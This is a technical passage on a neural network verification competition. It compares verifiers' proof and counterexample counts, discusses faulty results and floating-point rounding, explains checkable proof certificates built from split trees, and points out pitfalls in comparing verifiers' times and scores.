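α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. More than half of the remaining 209 involved vision transformers (77) or CIFAR100 classifiers (40).

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes and mixed-integer programming with branch and bound on a GPU. The group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck proved 35 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, and 22 of the 35 were on the benchmarks for vision transformers and for networks used in computer systems.

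SuperSimple first attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries a proof with CROWN, and finally tries one with α-CROWN. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, entered it to show how much such a basic method can do. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The difference of 1,438 proofs does not measure the effect of splitting neurons, for several reasons:

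- SuperSimple ran on a computer without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN used one.
- It has results for only 17 benchmarks. Most other tools proved nearly everything on two of the missing ones, where α,β-CROWN has 138 proofs, so SuperSimple may have failed there for technical reasons.
- The designers of three image benchmarks had removed the properties that basic bound propagation could prove. α,β-CROWN has 389 of its proofs on these benchmarks, and SuperSimple has none.
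- α,β-CROWN also splits input ranges, adds cutting planes and uses a MIP solver on smaller networks.

The language benchmark allows a fairer comparison. Its networks each have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. With one hidden layer, α-CROWN's best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangles, so a faster computer would probably not have helped SuperSimple much. It proved 161 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418. The other 257 proofs needed more than the triangle relaxation, although the results don't show whether the tools split neurons, split inputs or used another method. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, by contrast, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly needed.

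Even when networks are trained to be easy to verify, some of their properties can take too long to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods for this purpose and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out without an answer on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, and those runs would take about 35 days one after another.

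Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. The table shows two of the six networks, both tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Highest possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The standard network has more images proved robust, but the wide one could be more robust if most of its undecided images are robust. The competition used 60 properties from the six networks, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, Vibecheck proved 22 and SuperSimple proved none. Each tool refuted 11.

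### Wrong verdicts and rounding

The competition deducts 15 times as many points for a faulty result as it awards for a correct one. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 language problems but scored zero on that benchmark because it also had 86 faulty results. Agate, a new tool, had 955 faulty results in total, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

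False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties and got full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the CIFAR100 classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 proofs may all be right, but the vision transformer benchmark could hardly have exposed an error, because its designers had removed nearly all properties that an attack could refute. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

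*SoundnessBench* (2024) hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, so a tool that reports a proof for such a problem must be wrong. α,β-CROWN's only faulty result in 2026 was on a benchmark of this type. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* instead constructs properties that are known to be true, which exposes false counterexamples. These tests revealed problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, as well as a programming error.

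Rounding can make the verifier's result disagree with the network's behavior even if the verifier has no bugs. Suppose the constant in the small network is 2.00000001 instead of 2.5. In exact arithmetic, the minimum of y is then 0.00000001, so y > 0 holds. But the 32-bit numbers that many networks use are about 0.0000002 apart just above 2, so the computer stores the constant as exactly 2. The network it runs outputs 0 when x1 = 1, which is a counterexample to y > 0.

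A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for its GPU mode. Branch and bound is particularly vulnerable to rounding errors because it may close thousands of subproblems with bounds barely above zero, and one wrong bound invalidates the proof.

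Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise tools that had proved the property.

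### Split trees as proofs

A verifier can output a proof that a simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. A finished split tree is already most of this proof, since it shows that the leaves cover every case. The rest is a short calculation for each leaf, in which the checker multiplies known inequalities by a set of multipliers from the verifier and adds up the results. For the small network, the whole proof consists of two splits and three sets of multipliers.

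| Leaf | y with the phases fixed | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | At least 1.5 − x1/2 + x2/2 | 1/2 for x1 ≤ 1 and 1/2 for x2 ≥ −1 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1 and 1 for x2 ≤ 1 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 | y ≥ 0.5 |

The first leaf also relies on the triangle of z2, whose upper side depends on the limits −2 and 2. The proof must therefore justify those limits too, with separate multipliers. Marabou's proofs include these steps as *lemmas*.

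*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this kind of proof for verifiers that use LPs and splits. The checker goes through the tree and mainly adds up multiples of inequalities. It never has to divide, which makes its arithmetic more stable than the verifier's. If a rounding error has invalidated a leaf, the check fails there and the user gets a warning. The certificates in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) use exact fractions, so checking them involves no rounding.

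The checker could itself contain a bug, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) develops one designed to be proved correct. On the same ACAS Xu proofs, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the existing one but still ran in reasonable time.

The proof also grows with the search, because the proof tree copies the verifier's search tree and has a separate argument for every leaf (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). A search like the one for the quadrotor controller, with 1.1 billion subproblems, would need hundreds of millions of these arguments. Better splits therefore shorten both the search and the proof. But probably no format keeps proofs short for every network. A counterexample is always a short proof that a property is false, but if every true property also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether they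 are equal is a major open problem, and they may well not be.

For verifiers based on bound propagation, the slopes α and multipliers β could serve the same purpose, because a checker can use them to recompute each leaf's bound. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Reading a comparison of verifiers

Average times can make the weaker verifier look faster if they cover only solved problems. Suppose verifiers A and B each solve nine easy problems in one second apiece, but on a tenth, A times out after 1,000 seconds and B finishes in 900. Over solved problems, A averages 1 second and B about 91. If the timeout counts as 1,000 seconds, A's average rises to about 101. This still understates B's advantage, because A might have needed days to solve the tenth problem.

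Problems that no verifier solves cause a different distortion. Every method takes the full time limit on these problems, which pulls the ratio between the methods' times towards 1. Fukuda and colleagues avoid this by computing time ratios only over problems that at least one method solved. Their ratio therefore leaves out the hardest problems, and it changes if someone adds a method that solves some of them.

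The choice of problems matters just as much. A test set that excludes everything basic bound propagation can prove makes splitting look more important than it is for an average property, while one with many easy properties hides its value. Even the gain from a single method varies between tests. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the α,β-CROWN team states that Clip-and-Verify can save over half the running time on some stability proofs, about twice the saving on the controllers described earlier.

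The language benchmark weighs heavily in the total counts because it contains almost a third of all problems in the main track. The competition score instead gives every benchmark the same weight, even one with only 12 problems. PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT although it proved fewer properties, partly because it had no faulty results. Under both measures, a tool gets the same credit for an answer after one second as for one just before the time limit.

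Finally, a result can depend on how well someone has tuned the verifier. In the 2025 competition, teams chose their settings before the final test problems became public, so they could not tune to individual problems. They could still tune to a type of benchmark, and several benchmarks return every year. NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout, while NNV's team chooses a method for each benchmark. A user with a different network may therefore get results closer to the competition's from NeuralSAT than from NNV.
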